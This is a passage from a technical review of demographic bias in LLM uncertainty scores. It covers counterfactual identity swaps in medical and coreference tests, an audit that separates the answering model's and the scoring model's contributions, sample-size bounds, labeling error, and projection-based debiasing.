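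Abstention can treat groups unequally even when a human makes the final decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines systems that hide a prediction from the human decision-maker when its entropy is above a threshold. It warns that this can amplify existing disparities where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, because the model's help is then withheld most often in their cases. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that abstention based on confidence affects small subgroups most, and that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups. A check on women as a whole could therefore miss a high false-split rate for, say, women with names from one region. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy among the predictions their systems kept and left the fairness of unequal abstention rates to future work. If a scoring model makes too many false splits,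 most of the harm would appear in those rates.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) comes closest to observing such gaps in a real score. It computed a form of semantic entropy for machine translations and found that most of the gender and other bias cues it tested, including pronouns and names, significantly affected the scores. The study does not separate the scoring model's contribution from that of the translation models, which may really be less certain about some groups than others.

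## Group gaps that come from the answering model itself

Uncertainty scores can differ between groups even if the scoring model is unbiased, because the answering model's answers may vary more for one group than for another. Multiple-choice questions make this easy to study because each sampled answer is one of a fixed set of options. A program can count the choices, so no second model has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

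### One added sentence in a medical question

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, took 2,364 four-option questions about adult patients from a collection of US medical licensing questions. They left out questions that already mentioned sexual orientation, religion or psychiatry. Near the end of each case description, they added one sentence, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient identifies as heterosexual". Other versions described the patient as Catholic, Muslim or atheist, or combined a religious label with an orientation. The added sentence was meant to be irrelevant to the diagnosis or treatment, so the correct option stayed the same.

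Nine language models answered each version ten times, with the options reshuffled each time. A program read off the chosen options and computed the entropy H of the ten choices. The researchers turned this into a confidence by dividing by log 4, the largest possible entropy for four options, and subtracting from 1:

c = 1 − H / log 4.

The researchers call this semantic entropy, but it involves no entailment or embedding model. The program couldn't read every reply, but they found no significant difference between versions in how often it failed. The differences in confidence therefore come from the answering models.

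The table gives the results for six of the nine models. In each column of changes, the first figure is for "heterosexual" and the second for "homosexual". Changes in accuracy and confidence are in percentage points, and changes in the Brier score are relative to its original value.

| Model | Accuracy | Change | Brier score | Change | Confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 / −7.2 | 0.10 | +13.5% / +32.0% | 74.9% | −2.0 / −5.5 |
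| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.7 / −2.9 | 0.08 | +13.6% / +29.3% | 85.9% | −1.0 / −2.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 / −1.4 | 0.07 | −1.6% / +6.0% | 92.7% | −0.8 / −1.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 / −3.1 | 0.12 | +9.0% / +10.8% | 91.5% | +0.1 / −0.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.4% | −0.3 / −1.0 | 0.17 | +1.6% / +6.0% | 83.2% | −0.6 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.6% | +0.7 / −0.3 | 0.24 | +1.0% / +3.7% | 64.8% | −0.5 / −1.3 |

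With "homosexual", accuracy and confidence fell and the Brier score rose in all nine models. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant in seven. Accuracy fell most in OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained for medicine.

The "heterosexual" sentence, which Testoni and Calixto treat as nearly neutral, also lowered accuracy in eight of the nine models. The difference between the two sentences' effects therefore measures unequal treatment better than the full drop does. That difference is about 4.5 points for OpenBioLLM-70B and half a point for GPT-5.1. The study didn't test an added sentence unrelated to identity, so it can't show whether the "heterosexual" drop comes from mentioning orientation or from adding any sentence at all.

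The size of the effect depends on the phrasing. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" only reduced OpenBioLLM-70B's loss from 7.2 points to 6.4, while moving the information into the opening description of the patient reduced it to 3.5. On a separate set of 423 questions about psychiatry and substance use, the two orientations had similar effects on the four models tested, though the smaller sample makes differences harder to detect.

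The religious labels alone had smaller and less consistent effects. The paper also concludes that orientation and religion compound each other, but across the nine models and three religious labels, the two labels together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects in only 8 of 27 cases. In one of those cases, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 5.6 points for a homosexual Catholic patient, against 2.4 and 1.1 for the two labels separately. OpenBioLLM-70B lost less when the patient was described as both homosexual and Muslim (2.7 points) than when the patient was described only as homosexual.

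### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score rises when a model becomes less accurate, even if the model stays perfectly calibrated. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.090. If both figures fall to 88%, the model is still perfectly calibrated, but its score rises 17% to 0.106. The higher Brier scores therefore don't prove Testoni and Calixto's claim that confidence did not fall far enough to keep the models calibrated. In an appendix, they say that they don't treat the Brier score as a pure measure of calibration.

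Expected calibration error is more direct evidence of a loss of calibration. With "homosexual", it rose in all nine models, by between 0.01 percentage points (GPT-5.1) and 3.57 (Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B). For OpenBioLLM-70B, it rose from 5.0% to 6.9%, and AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.869, so the model's confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Because GPT-5.1's calibration error barely changed, its higher Brier score probably reflects its extra mistakes more than a loss of calibration.

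The conversion from entropy to confidence also affects these figures. If a model picks the same option nine times out of ten, the formula gives a confidence of 0.77, not 0.9. A model that is right 90% of the time on such questions would look underconfident, even though 90% of its samples agree.

As a check, the researchers measured four of the models' confidence using the probability each assigned to its chosen option letter. OpenBioLLM-70B's Brier score rose by 23.7% when the patient was described as "homosexual" and by 4.3% when described as "heterosexual", so its sensitivity to the patient's orientation doesn't depend on how the study turned samples into a score.

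### Open-ended answers, grouped by another model

Testoni and Calixto then removed the answer options and had three models answer in their own words. This requires a scoring model, so they gave GPT-5-mini the question and the sampled answers and had it group those with the same clinical meaning. They told it to ignore differences in wording and amount of detail, which should prevent some of the false splits that entailment models make. The table uses the same layout as before.

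| Model | Accuracy | Change | Brier score | Change | Confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.1% | −1.5 / −3.6 | 0.32 | 0.0% / −3.3% | 70.8% | −1.4 / −3.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.5% | +0.2 / −1.8 | 0.38 | −1.6% / +1.0% | 87.9% | −0.5 / −1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.3% | −0.6 / −3.8 | 0.24 | −4.4% / +5.3% | 90.2% | −1.8 / −2.3 |

Accuracy fell significantly in all three models with "homosexual", so the loss isn't confined to multiple-choice questions. Brier scores worsened for GPT-5.1 and slightly for Qwen3-30B but improved for Llama-3.1-8B, probably because that model had been far too confident and lowering its confidence brought that confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

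In one open-ended case, the patient had cirrhosis and failing kidneys. GPT-5.1 correctly attributed the kidney failure to the liver disease when the patient was described as heterosexual. When the patient was described as homosexual, it attributed the failure to kidney damage from HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high. A score based on disagreement between samples can't detect such an error if the model repeats it in most of them.

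The open-ended results can't show whether GPT-5-mini treated the demographic groups equally. If it split answers about homosexual patients more often, confidence would fall as the table shows. GPT-5.1's confidence fell by 2.3 points here and by 1.3 in the multiple-choice test, but the extra point isn't a measure of bias in the grouping, because free answers can differ in more ways than a choice among four options and GPT-5.1 itself may have varied more. Separating the two effects would require grouping the same answers again with only the identity words changed.

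GPT-5-mini also judged whether one randomly chosen answer from each group of answers was correct, and the whole group received that label. A grouping error could therefore change both the confidence and the recorded accuracy. A clinician independently labelled 82 answers and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 89% of them, which supports its judgments of correctness. The check on grouping was weaker, because the researchers inspected 50 groups only to see whether the answers within each had similar meanings. This can reveal answers that were wrongly grouped together, but finding answers that were wrongly separated requires comparing different groups.

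### Confidence in pronouns and occupations

Two other projects measured group differences using token probabilities instead of a scoring model. Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models*, built a test set called WinoIdentity. Each sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the language model has to say which occupation the pronoun refers to. The researchers made 245,700 prompts from 1,575 sentences with masculine and feminine pronouns by adding either one of 25 identity words, such as "poor" or "transgender", or none. They placed the word before the occupation the pronoun refers to or before the other one, or they placed contrasting words before both.

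Their measure of confidence is

CC = P(correct occupation) − P(other occupation),

which is close to 1 when the model is confidently right and negative when it prefers the wrong occupation. For an attribute such as wealth, they averaged CC for each combination of identity word and pronoun and took the highest average minus the lowest. They call this the coreference confidence disparity.

Of the five models tested, Mistral-7B had some of the largest disparities. In sentences where the grammar settles the answer and the identity word describes the correct occupation, its disparity was 0.40 for wealth, 0.39 for body type and 0.38 for disability, but only 0.06 for being cisgender or transgender. The largest disparity in the study was 0.47, for sexual orientation in Mixtral, in ambiguous sentences where contrasting identity words describe the two occupations.

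Words unrelated to identity also lower confidence. On the grammatically clear sentences with masculine pronouns, Llama 3 70B had an average CC of 0.85 with no added word, 0.50 with words such as "relaxed" and "confused", and 0.26 with words about disability. Words for privileged groups, such as "White" and "cisgender", generally lowered CC too. Arif Khan and colleagues report that the non-identity words hardly changed the difference between masculine and feminine pronouns, and they conclude that the larger disparities are specific to identity. But their figure for non-identity words compares the two pronouns one word at a time, while their figure for identity words compares the extremes across several words and both pronouns. Comparing extremes would tend to give a larger number even for words such as "relaxed" and "confused".

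CC also combines confidence with correctness. A group's average CC can be low because the model has low confidence or because it is confidently wrong, and only low confidence would raise an uncertainty score. With "mechanic" as the correct occupation, for example, Mistral's average CC was −0.07 for feminine pronouns and −0.24 when the woman was also gay. The lower value means a stronger preference for the wrong occupation, so an uncertainty score might not rise.

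UCerF, a measure from Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, compares certainty and correctness in matched pairs of sentences. Let c be the model's certainty on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's "desirability" D is c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. For two versions of a sentence that differ only in the pronoun,

U = 1 − ½ |D₁ − D₂|.

U is 1 if the model behaves identically in both versions and 0 if it is fully certain in both but right in only one. In one sentence, a physician compliments a nurse on "her" or "his" thoroughness. With "her", Falcon-40B gave "nurse" a probability of 83% and "physician" 1.7%. With "his", the probabilities were 38.6% and 37.1%. The model correctly favors "nurse" both times, so comparing accuracy would show no difference. D is 0.90 with "her" and 0.00 with "his", and U is 0.55.

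Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 31,756 new sentences about gender and occupation that human annotators had checked. Among the sentences with a clear answer, Mistral-7B was right 80% of the time but had the lowest average U (0.68), which the researchers attribute to its confidence in biased mistakes. Pythia-1B, the least accurate model, was right 65% of the time but had the highest average U (0.82). Its certainty was always low, so it could not differ much between pronouns. A good UCerF score therefore doesn't mean that a model is useful, or even that its uncertainty scores are informative. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) also found different calibration errors for masculine and feminine pronouns, but they counted a prediction as correct when it matched human annotators' stereotypes.

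### When the groups are the annotators

In content moderation, a gap can also depend on whose judgment counts as correct. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models that classify hate speech. Their groups are the people who labelled the messages (white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women), not the people the messages describe.

For each message and annotator, the researchers computed the model's Brier score against that person's label and subtracted its score against the majority label. They sorted the differences into negative, zero and positive, then measured the gap between each group's shares and those of all annotators together. On one dataset of 44,671 messages, the gaps were mostly larger for non-white annotators. The researchers drew a general conclusion about non-white people from this, but on the other dataset non-white men had the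 smallest gap for ten of the eleven models. The measure also tends to favour whichever group supplied most of the labels, because that group largely determines the overall shares.

Urbinati and colleagues found no significant relationship between uncertainty and F₁, a standard measure of classification accuracy, but they tested only eleven models and could easily have missed a real relationship. Their more useful point for uncertainty scoring is that a moderation model can look reliable against the majority's labels and less reliable against a particular group's labels. This is a different problem from treating text about that group differently, and a test for one won't detect the other.

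### When a difference in scores is warranted

A model that knows less about a group should be less certain about it. *SpanUQ* (2026), a method for scoring parts of an answer, includes biographies of famous and obscure people in its training data. The reference uncertainty averages 0.48 for people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 10,000 views a month and 0.16 for those with more than 100,000. Suppose 80% of the questions about one group concern obscure people and 20% famous ones, and the shares are reversed for another group. Uncertainty would then average 0.42 for the first group and 0.22 for the second, even if neither the answering model nor the scoring model reacted to group membership.

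A difference in uncertainty scores between groups is *warranted* to the extent that it reflects a difference in how often the model's answers are right. The rest is *unwarranted* and counts as a group gap. Raw averages combine the two, so higher average uncertainty for one group doesn't by itself show that the score is biased.

A difference in confidence between groups can be warranted and still come from unfair treatment. OpenBioLLM-70B answered questions about homosexual patients less accurately for no medical reason, but lower confidence in those answers was appropriate because more of them were wrong. Adjusting the score to equalize confidence would hide the extra errors from people who rely on it. To remove the unfairness, a developer would have to fix the answers.

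Scores can also fail in the opposite way, by not differing between groups when they should. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell three points with "homosexual" but its confidence hardly changed, so its scores barely reflected the extra errors. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, found a larger mismatch when they asked 21 models 1,064 questions about local culture in eleven languages. When stating a confidence above 90%, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. Repeated samples often varied between right and wrong answers, so a score based on sampling might detect some of the uncertainty that the stated confidence misses.

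Popularity may explain some of this overconfidence. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) found that about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers to questions about films, songs and basketball players named something better known than the correct answer. For example, a model asked who directed an obscure film may name a more famous director. For most of the models and topics tested, models were also more confident in wrong answers that were more popular or appeared more often alongside the subject of the question. A model could therefore give confident wrong answers to questions about a little-known group, when its lack of knowledge should make it uncertain.

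Comparing confidence only among correct answers can show a gap between groups even when the score is perfectly calibrated for both. Suppose every answer about group A has a confidence of 90%, while half the answers about group B have 90% and half have 50%, and all these confidences are accurate. Out of 100 answers about group B, 45 of the confident ones and 25 of the others are right, so the average confidence among right answers is 76%, against 90% for group A. A better way to test for an unwarranted gap is to take answers with the same confidence and check whether they are right equally often in both groups.

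The result can also depend on how researchers match the questions. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) compared seven models' confidence on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The study compares languages, not groups mentioned in the text, but the problem of comparison is the same. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. When Grimbly lowered English accuracy to the level in the African languages by keeping only the hardest English questions, the gap almost disappeared, because confidence also ranked answers poorly on those questions.

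Grimbly then compared questions of equal difficulty, measured by how often other models got the English version wrong. Between 54% and 91% of the original difference remained, depending on the method. But accuracy was still lower in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so the remaining difference could mean either that confidence works less well in those languages or that the questions are harder for the models there. A counterfactual swap avoids part of this problem because both versions ask the same question. The medical results show that accuracy can still differ between the versions, so comparing their scores also requires the accuracy of each.

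## Measuring the scoring model's share of a group gap

A gap between two groups' uncertainty scores can come from the answering model, the scoring model or both. No published study seems to have separated the two models' shares of such a gap, so the audit below combines methods from related research. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) come close in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*. They ask a language model the same question about people with, for example, male and female names, and test whether the answers differ more between the groups than within them. But a second language model judges how similar the answers are by checking which claims in one answer the other entails, so bias in the second model could create a difference or hide one.

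### Swapping the group in stored answers

The audit starts with questions that mention someone from group A, and the answering model gives ten answers to each. A program then copies the questions and answers, replacing the group word or name throughout with one for group B, and the scoring model scores both versions. Because the answering model doesn't run again, the two versions make the same claims in the same words apart from the swap. The correct grouping of the answers is therefore the same, so any change in the score comes from the scoring model.

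Let Y_A be the stored answers to a question, Y_A→B the swapped copy, and U the uncertainty score. The swap effect is

S = average over questions of [U(Y_A→B) − U(Y_A)].

S is positive if mentioning group B raises the score. The answers must stay in the same order because some grouping methods depend on that order. If the score weights answers by their token probabilities, the copy must keep the original weights, because new ones would mix the answering model's effect into S.

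### Changing the group in the prompt

Next, the auditor puts group B in the question itself and samples ten new answers, Y_B. People then sort Y_A and Y_B into groups by meaning. Let H be the entropy of the groups people make. The answering model's contribution is

V = average over questions of [H(Y_B) − H(Y_A)].

The full gap is G, the average of U(Y_B) − U(Y_A). S and V usually don't add up to G, and the remainder is informative:

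R = G − S − V = average of {[U(Y_B) − H(Y_B)] − [U(Y_A→B) − H(Y_A)]}.

The first square bracket is the scoring model's error on real answers about group B, and the second is its error on swapped answers. Both sets mention group B, so R reflects other differences between them, such as how much answer lengths vary. The scoring model's share of the gap is therefore S + R, and an audit that only swaps words would miss R.

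The table applies these formulas to invented numbers for four questions. Each cell shows how many of the ten answers fall into each group.

| Question | Y_A, sorted by people | Y_A, scoring model | Swapped copy, scoring model | Y_B, sorted by people | Y_B, scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9, 1 | 10 | 9, 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8, 2 |
| 3 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | 8, 1, 1 | 7, 3 | 7, 2, 1 |
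| 4 | 10 | 9, 1 | 8, 2 | 9, 1 | 8, 1, 1 |
| Average entropy (nats) | 0.125 | 0.206 | 0.366 | 0.234 | 0.567 |

The gap G is 0.36 nats. The scoring model causes about 70% of it, through S (0.16) and R (0.09). The answering model causes the remaining 0.11 (V), and whether that part is warranted depends on how often that model's answers about each group are right.

Swapping in the other direction, from Y_B to group A, gives a second estimate of S. If the two estimates differ much, the split between S and R depends on which answers the audit starts from, and the auditor should report both estimates.

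V and R also include random variation, because ten new answers would differ somewhat even if the question didn't change. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) shows how to measure this variation. It swaps one field, such as gender, in the profile of a simulated survey respondent and runs the language model again. Repeat runs without a swap gave an average standardised effect of about 0.09 for 100 respondents, so a swap effect of that size is no evidence of bias. According to the paper, this kind of effect size divides by the spread of the changes, so a tiny shift that is the same for everyone looks large. An audit of uncertainty scores should therefore also report S in nats.

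Ten answers also miss rare meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* uses a simple model of how common each meaning is, under which ten samples are expected to miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four. H is then too low, probably by more for the group with the more varied answers, which would make V too small. S compares two versions of the same ten answers, so it doesn't have this problem.

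### What to report for each group

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False-split rate | Of the answer pairs that people judge equivalent, the share that the program separates |
| False-merge rate | Of the answer pairs that people judge different, the share that the program puts together |
| Mean paired change | S, with a confidence interval |
| Correct answers flagged | Of the correct answers, the share with scores above the threshold in use |
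| AUROC | How well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, within each group and across groups |
| Calibration error | The difference between stated confidence and accuracy |

The auditor should calculate S separately for questions where people found one meaning and questions where they found several, because false splits and false merges can cancel out in a single average.

Published checks of grouping rarely give the two error rates. The audit in *Anchor and Check* found that 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. A false-merge rate would instead be a share of the pairs that should have stayed apart, and checking only merged pairs can't reveal false splits. An accuracy figure can also be cited for a model it wasn't measured on. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites audits with about 94% accuracy to justify using a language model for grouping. But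 the figure and the main type of error match the audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, which tested a DeBERTa entailment model.

Sorting responses by hand is slow, but a shortcut that Hoche and colleagues use to train their encoder would also work here. If a question has only one correct answer, any two correct responses must mean the same thing, and a correct response must differ in meaning from an incorrect one. Many pairs can therefore be classified from correctness labels alone. People would still have to compare pairs of incorrect responses, which may or may not mean the same thing. Replacing the name with a neutral placeholder in those pairs would keep the annotators' own biases out of the reference.

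AUROC can be perfect within each group even when the system treats the groups very differently. Suppose correct and incorrect answers score 0.1 and 0.5 for group A, and 0.4 and 0.8 for group B. AUROC is 1 in both groups, but a threshold of 0.3 flags every correct answer about group B and no correct answers about group A. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proposes a cross-group version, which here would be the probability that a correct answer about one group scores lower than an incorrect answer about the other. This also equals 1 in the example, because correct answers about group B (0.4) still score lower than incorrect answers about group A (0.5).

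Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, found the same blind spot in simulated scores for toxic comments. Their remedy, the Average Equality Gap, compares like with like. For correct answers it would be

½ − P(a correct answer about group A scores higher than one about group B).

It is 0 if neither group tends to score higher and 0.5 in the example above, where group B always does. It also misses differences in spread. If one group's scores vary more around the same average, none of the measures that Borkan and colleagues propose detects a difference, although more of that group's correct answers may land above a high threshold. The share of correct answers flagged at the threshold in use is closest to what users experience.

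### Swaps that change more than the group

Some swaps change which answers are equivalent. If a question is about a Muslim patient's fast, "during Ramadan" and "during his holy month" mean the same thing. After a swap to "Christian" they don't, so the scoring model should separate them. Other swaps don't change which answers are equivalent but produce a false or strange sentence, for example by changing a historical figure's sex. That strangeness may affect the scoring model's output.

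To build *Counter-GAP*, a test of gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) made four versions of each passage and had three annotators label every version. If the majority labels didn't match across all four, they threw out the whole set. They kept only 1,002 of 2,585 sets, even though they took the passages mainly from fiction, where a swap seldom contradicts known facts. They dropped some of the others for different reasons, either because the passages mentioned real people or to balance the genders. An uncertainty audit can apply the same rule by having people group both the original and the swapped answers, then discarding questions where the grouping changes. These questions will often be about religion or culture, so the result may provide little evidence about those subjects.

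A sentence can also be true and grammatical but unusual. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) put different racial labels into the same sentences and asked language models to classify the sentiment. The models misread positive or neutral sentences as negative more often than average when the label was "White". The researchers suspect this happens because writers tend to leave the majority group unstated, so "Black president" is common but "White president" is rare. Their experiments don't establish the cause. If they are right, changing "Black" to "White" in stored answers could raise the uncertainty score just because the phrase is rare, and S would then understate the disadvantage for text about Black people. Entailment-based bias tests are also brittle, which is another reason to try several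 wordings.

### Separating the group from the name

Names avoid the odd phrase, but almost any change of name moves the score a little. Xie and colleagues measured how much of the apparent gender bias this explains. In one passage, Tom and Herbert both know Julia and Maria. One new version exchanges the two men's names and the two women's names, so every role keeps its gender. Two more versions give the men's roles to the women and the women's to the men, with the pronouns changed to fit. *I_within* is the share of same-gender pairs of versions in which the model gets one right and the other wrong, and *I_across* is the same share for pairs that differ in gender. The measure of bias is

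ΔI = I_across − I_within.

| Model | I_within | I_across | ΔI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 15.97% | 20.76% | 4.79 points |
| BERT-large | 10.28% | 12.57% | 2.30 points |
| SpanBERT-base | 11.08% | 13.62% | 2.54 points |
| SpanBERT-large | 6.04% | 7.53% | 1.50 points |

About four fifths of the inconsistency across genders also appears when names change within the same gender. The rest is statistically significant for all four models. An audit that replaced one man's name with one woman's and attributed the whole effect to gender would overstate the bias roughly fivefold.

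Subtracting accuracies instead hides some of the bias. BERT-large was only 0.5 points more accurate on the masculine versions, which wasn't a significant difference, because passages where it did better with men partly cancelled those where it did better with women. Comparing texts that happen to be about men or women is even worse. SpanBERT-large was 3.2 points more accurate for women on the original passages alone, but 1.9 points more accurate for men when all four versions of every passage were included.

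For an uncertainty score, the equivalent of ΔI is

average |U(name from the other group) − U(original)| − average |U(another name from the same group) − U(original)|.

This ignores the direction of the change, so the auditor should also calculate S. The calculation should use many names from each group so that no single name determines the result.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that judge the urgency of emergency patients, tests the two kinds of swap separately. One changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and the other changes Keisha to Aaliyah, another Black woman's name. This separates the effect of stated gender from the effect of the name, although Keisha is an unusual name for a man.

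None of these designs removes differences typical of a group's names, such as rarity. Someone with a rare name gets the worse score whatever the cause, so the main result should be based on names as they occur in the population. The developer could then repeat the test with names matched for frequency to check whether rarity is the cause.

### How many questions an audit needs

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated how large a test set must be to establish a gap between two groups. The method uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. For an observed gap δ, the number of examples must exceed

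n = (2σ² + 2Cδ/(3γ)) × log(2/(1 − ρ)) / δ²,

where ρ is the confidence level, C the largest possible cost of one error, γ the smaller group's share of the data and σ² the variance of each example's contribution to the gap. For a difference of 5 percentage points in accuracy, 95% confidence and equal groups, Ethayarajh gets 11,903 examples. WinoBias, then the largest test set for gender bias in pronoun resolution, has 3,160 and could establish only gaps of 9.75 points or more.

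Those figures assume the worst case, in which σ² is at its maximum of 4 and the model gets every example wrong. If it gets 20% wrong, σ² is about 0.8 and the required sample falls to about 2,450 examples, fewer than WinoBias has. The inequality is also conservative in practice. In Ethayarajh's trial on MultiNLI, with genres of text as the groups, the 95% intervals contained the true difference every time, even with samples of 100.

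Pairing reduces the number of questions needed much more. If a swap changes the flag on 10% of answer sets, adding it on 7.5% and removing it on 2.5%, the net gap is 5 points. The variance of the paired change is then under 0.1, and by Bernstein's inequality about 340 questions are enough. A net gap of 1 point, with 5% of the flags changing, still needs about 3,900. V and R need more questions than S because each compares two separate samples of answers.

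These counts assume independent observations. Trying ten names in each of 100 questions gives 1,000 scores but only 100 independent questions, so a confidence interval should come from resampling whole questions. Xu and colleagues don't allow for this kind of dependence. Their t-test treats 100 comparisons between groups and 90 within groups as separate observations, although they all come from the same 20 answers, ten per group. Running many tests can also produce false positives. They found significant gender differences for Claude 3 Sonnet in 5% of prompts, which is the rate expected by chance at a 5% significance level.

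A small audit that finds no gap hasn't ruled one out. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Ethayarajh recommends publishing the confidence interval along with the estimate, which shows how large a gap is still consistent with the data.

### Correctness labels with the same bias

Computing the share of correct answers flagged, AUROC or calibration error requires knowing which answers are correct. Researchers often label answers automatically by comparing them with reference answers, using word overlap, an embedding model or a language model. Liang and colleagues note that papers often don't state their criterion for correctness and compare results that used different criteria.

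Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what wrong labels do to AUROC. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(true AUROC − 0.5).

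If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.79 is measured as 0.73. The error affects all uncertainty methods in the same way, so their ranking doesn't change. But it can affect groups differently if the labels are worse for one of them. With a and b at 0.95 for group A and 0.85 for group B, the same true AUROC of 0.79 would be measured as 0.76 for A and 0.70 for B.

Labeling errors do more damage when they are correlated with the uncertainty score. Suppose the answering model gives 100 correct answers about group B, with all ten samples agreeing each time, and an entailment model both clusters the samples and checks the main answer against the reference. In ten cases, a rare name or a dialect feature causes the entailment model to split the samples into separate clusters, which raises the uncertainty score, and to miss the match with the reference, which labels the answer wrong. The system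 has flagged ten correct answers, but the evaluation counts them as caught errors, so the scoring model's bias makes the AUROC look better. Group B's accuracy also appears lower, which makes the group gap look warranted.

Santilli and colleagues demonstrated this distortion with the length of answers. They tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling correctness, on four datasets and four models. The number of tokens in an answer did well as an uncertainty score when correctness was labelled by word overlap or embeddings, but came last when language models did the labelling. Four people also annotated each of 450 answers, and the language models' labels agreed best with theirs. Santilli and colleagues didn't test demographic words, but they suggest that rare words could both raise uncertainty and cause false mismatches. Rare names may do the same.

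Using a language model as judge is safer only if it isn't also the scoring model, and Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model for both. In Testoni and Calixto's open-ended medical test, GPT-5-mini was both judge and scoring model. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, recommend calculating AUROC with several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the variation caused by the choice of judge. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, and models trained on similar text may well share one. The same paper shows that the choice of labelling method can change how uncertainty methods rank. Semantic entropy ranked among the top three in 12.5% of comparisons under the averaged judges, and in 33% under the labelling method that favoured it most. An auditor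 should therefore choose the labelling method before seeing any group results.

Their other remedy is to use tasks whose answers a program can check exactly. An audit could ask for a year or a number, as in "When did Jelani open the clinic?", with the facts supplied in the question. A program can find "1987" in any sentence, while the scoring model still has to compare whole sentences that contain the name. For other questions, people need to label a sample of answers about each group, and the auditor should report the judge's agreement with those labels separately for each group.

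## Reducing bias in the scoring model

A developer can try to reduce bias in a scoring model by changing the vectors it computes, its training data or its input text, or by using a different model. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on other tasks, usually for gender alone. The tests below show how a remedy changes comparisons between texts, but none measured the gap in uncertainty scores between demographic groups, so a remedy's effect on the final score still needs an audit.

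### Removing a direction from the vectors

Projection assumes that a model represents gender mostly along one direction in its vector space. Dev and colleagues find this direction by taking the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" and scaling it to length 1. Call the result g. They then replace every word vector v with

v′ = v − (v · g) g,

which has no component along g. For nationality they use the direction in which the vectors of eight nationality words vary most, and for religion the two directions in which eight words such as "Catholic" and "Hindu" vary most.

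The table shows what this did to the average probability of the neutral label on their test pairs.

| Word representation | Bias removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Gender | 0.387 | 0.480 |
| GloVe | Nationality | 0.713 | 0.808 |
| GloVe | Religion | 0.710 | 0.794 |
| ELMo | Gender | 0.417 | 0.488 |
| ELMo | Nationality | 0.698 | 0.624 |
| BERT | Gender | 0.421 | 0.516 |

Removing gender from the embeddings barely changed accuracy on SNLI's test pairs, which went from 86.98% to 87.20% with GloVe and from 90.22% to 90.23% with BERT. But much of the bias remained. Even the best model for gender, based on BERT, labeled only 53% of the pairs that test for gender bias as neutral. For sentences pairing "rude" with "Iraqi", the GloVe model's average probability of entailment fell from 0.99 to 0.63, when it should be close to 0.

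ELMo computes three layers of vectors, and only the first gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Removing the gender direction from all three layers raised the neutral probability to 0.423, while removing a random direction raised it to 0.428. The improvement in the table came from changing only the first layer. For nationality and religion, even this change made the results worse, and other ways of defining the direction didn't help. Dev and colleagues suspect that the later layers reintroduce the bias from the surrounding words.

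The BERT result matters most for current scoring models. When the researchers applied the projection to an already trained entailment model, the neutral probability fell from 0.421 to 0.396. It rose to 0.516 only when they also applied the projection during entailment training. A developer therefore probably can't fix a ready-made DeBERTa model by editing its input vectors, and would have to repeat the training on MNLI.

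Embedding models are easier to change because the developer can project the finished answer vectors. If u and v have length 1, their new similarity is

cos(u′, v′) = [u · v − (u · g)(v · g)] / √{[1 − (u · g)²][1 − (v · g)²]}.

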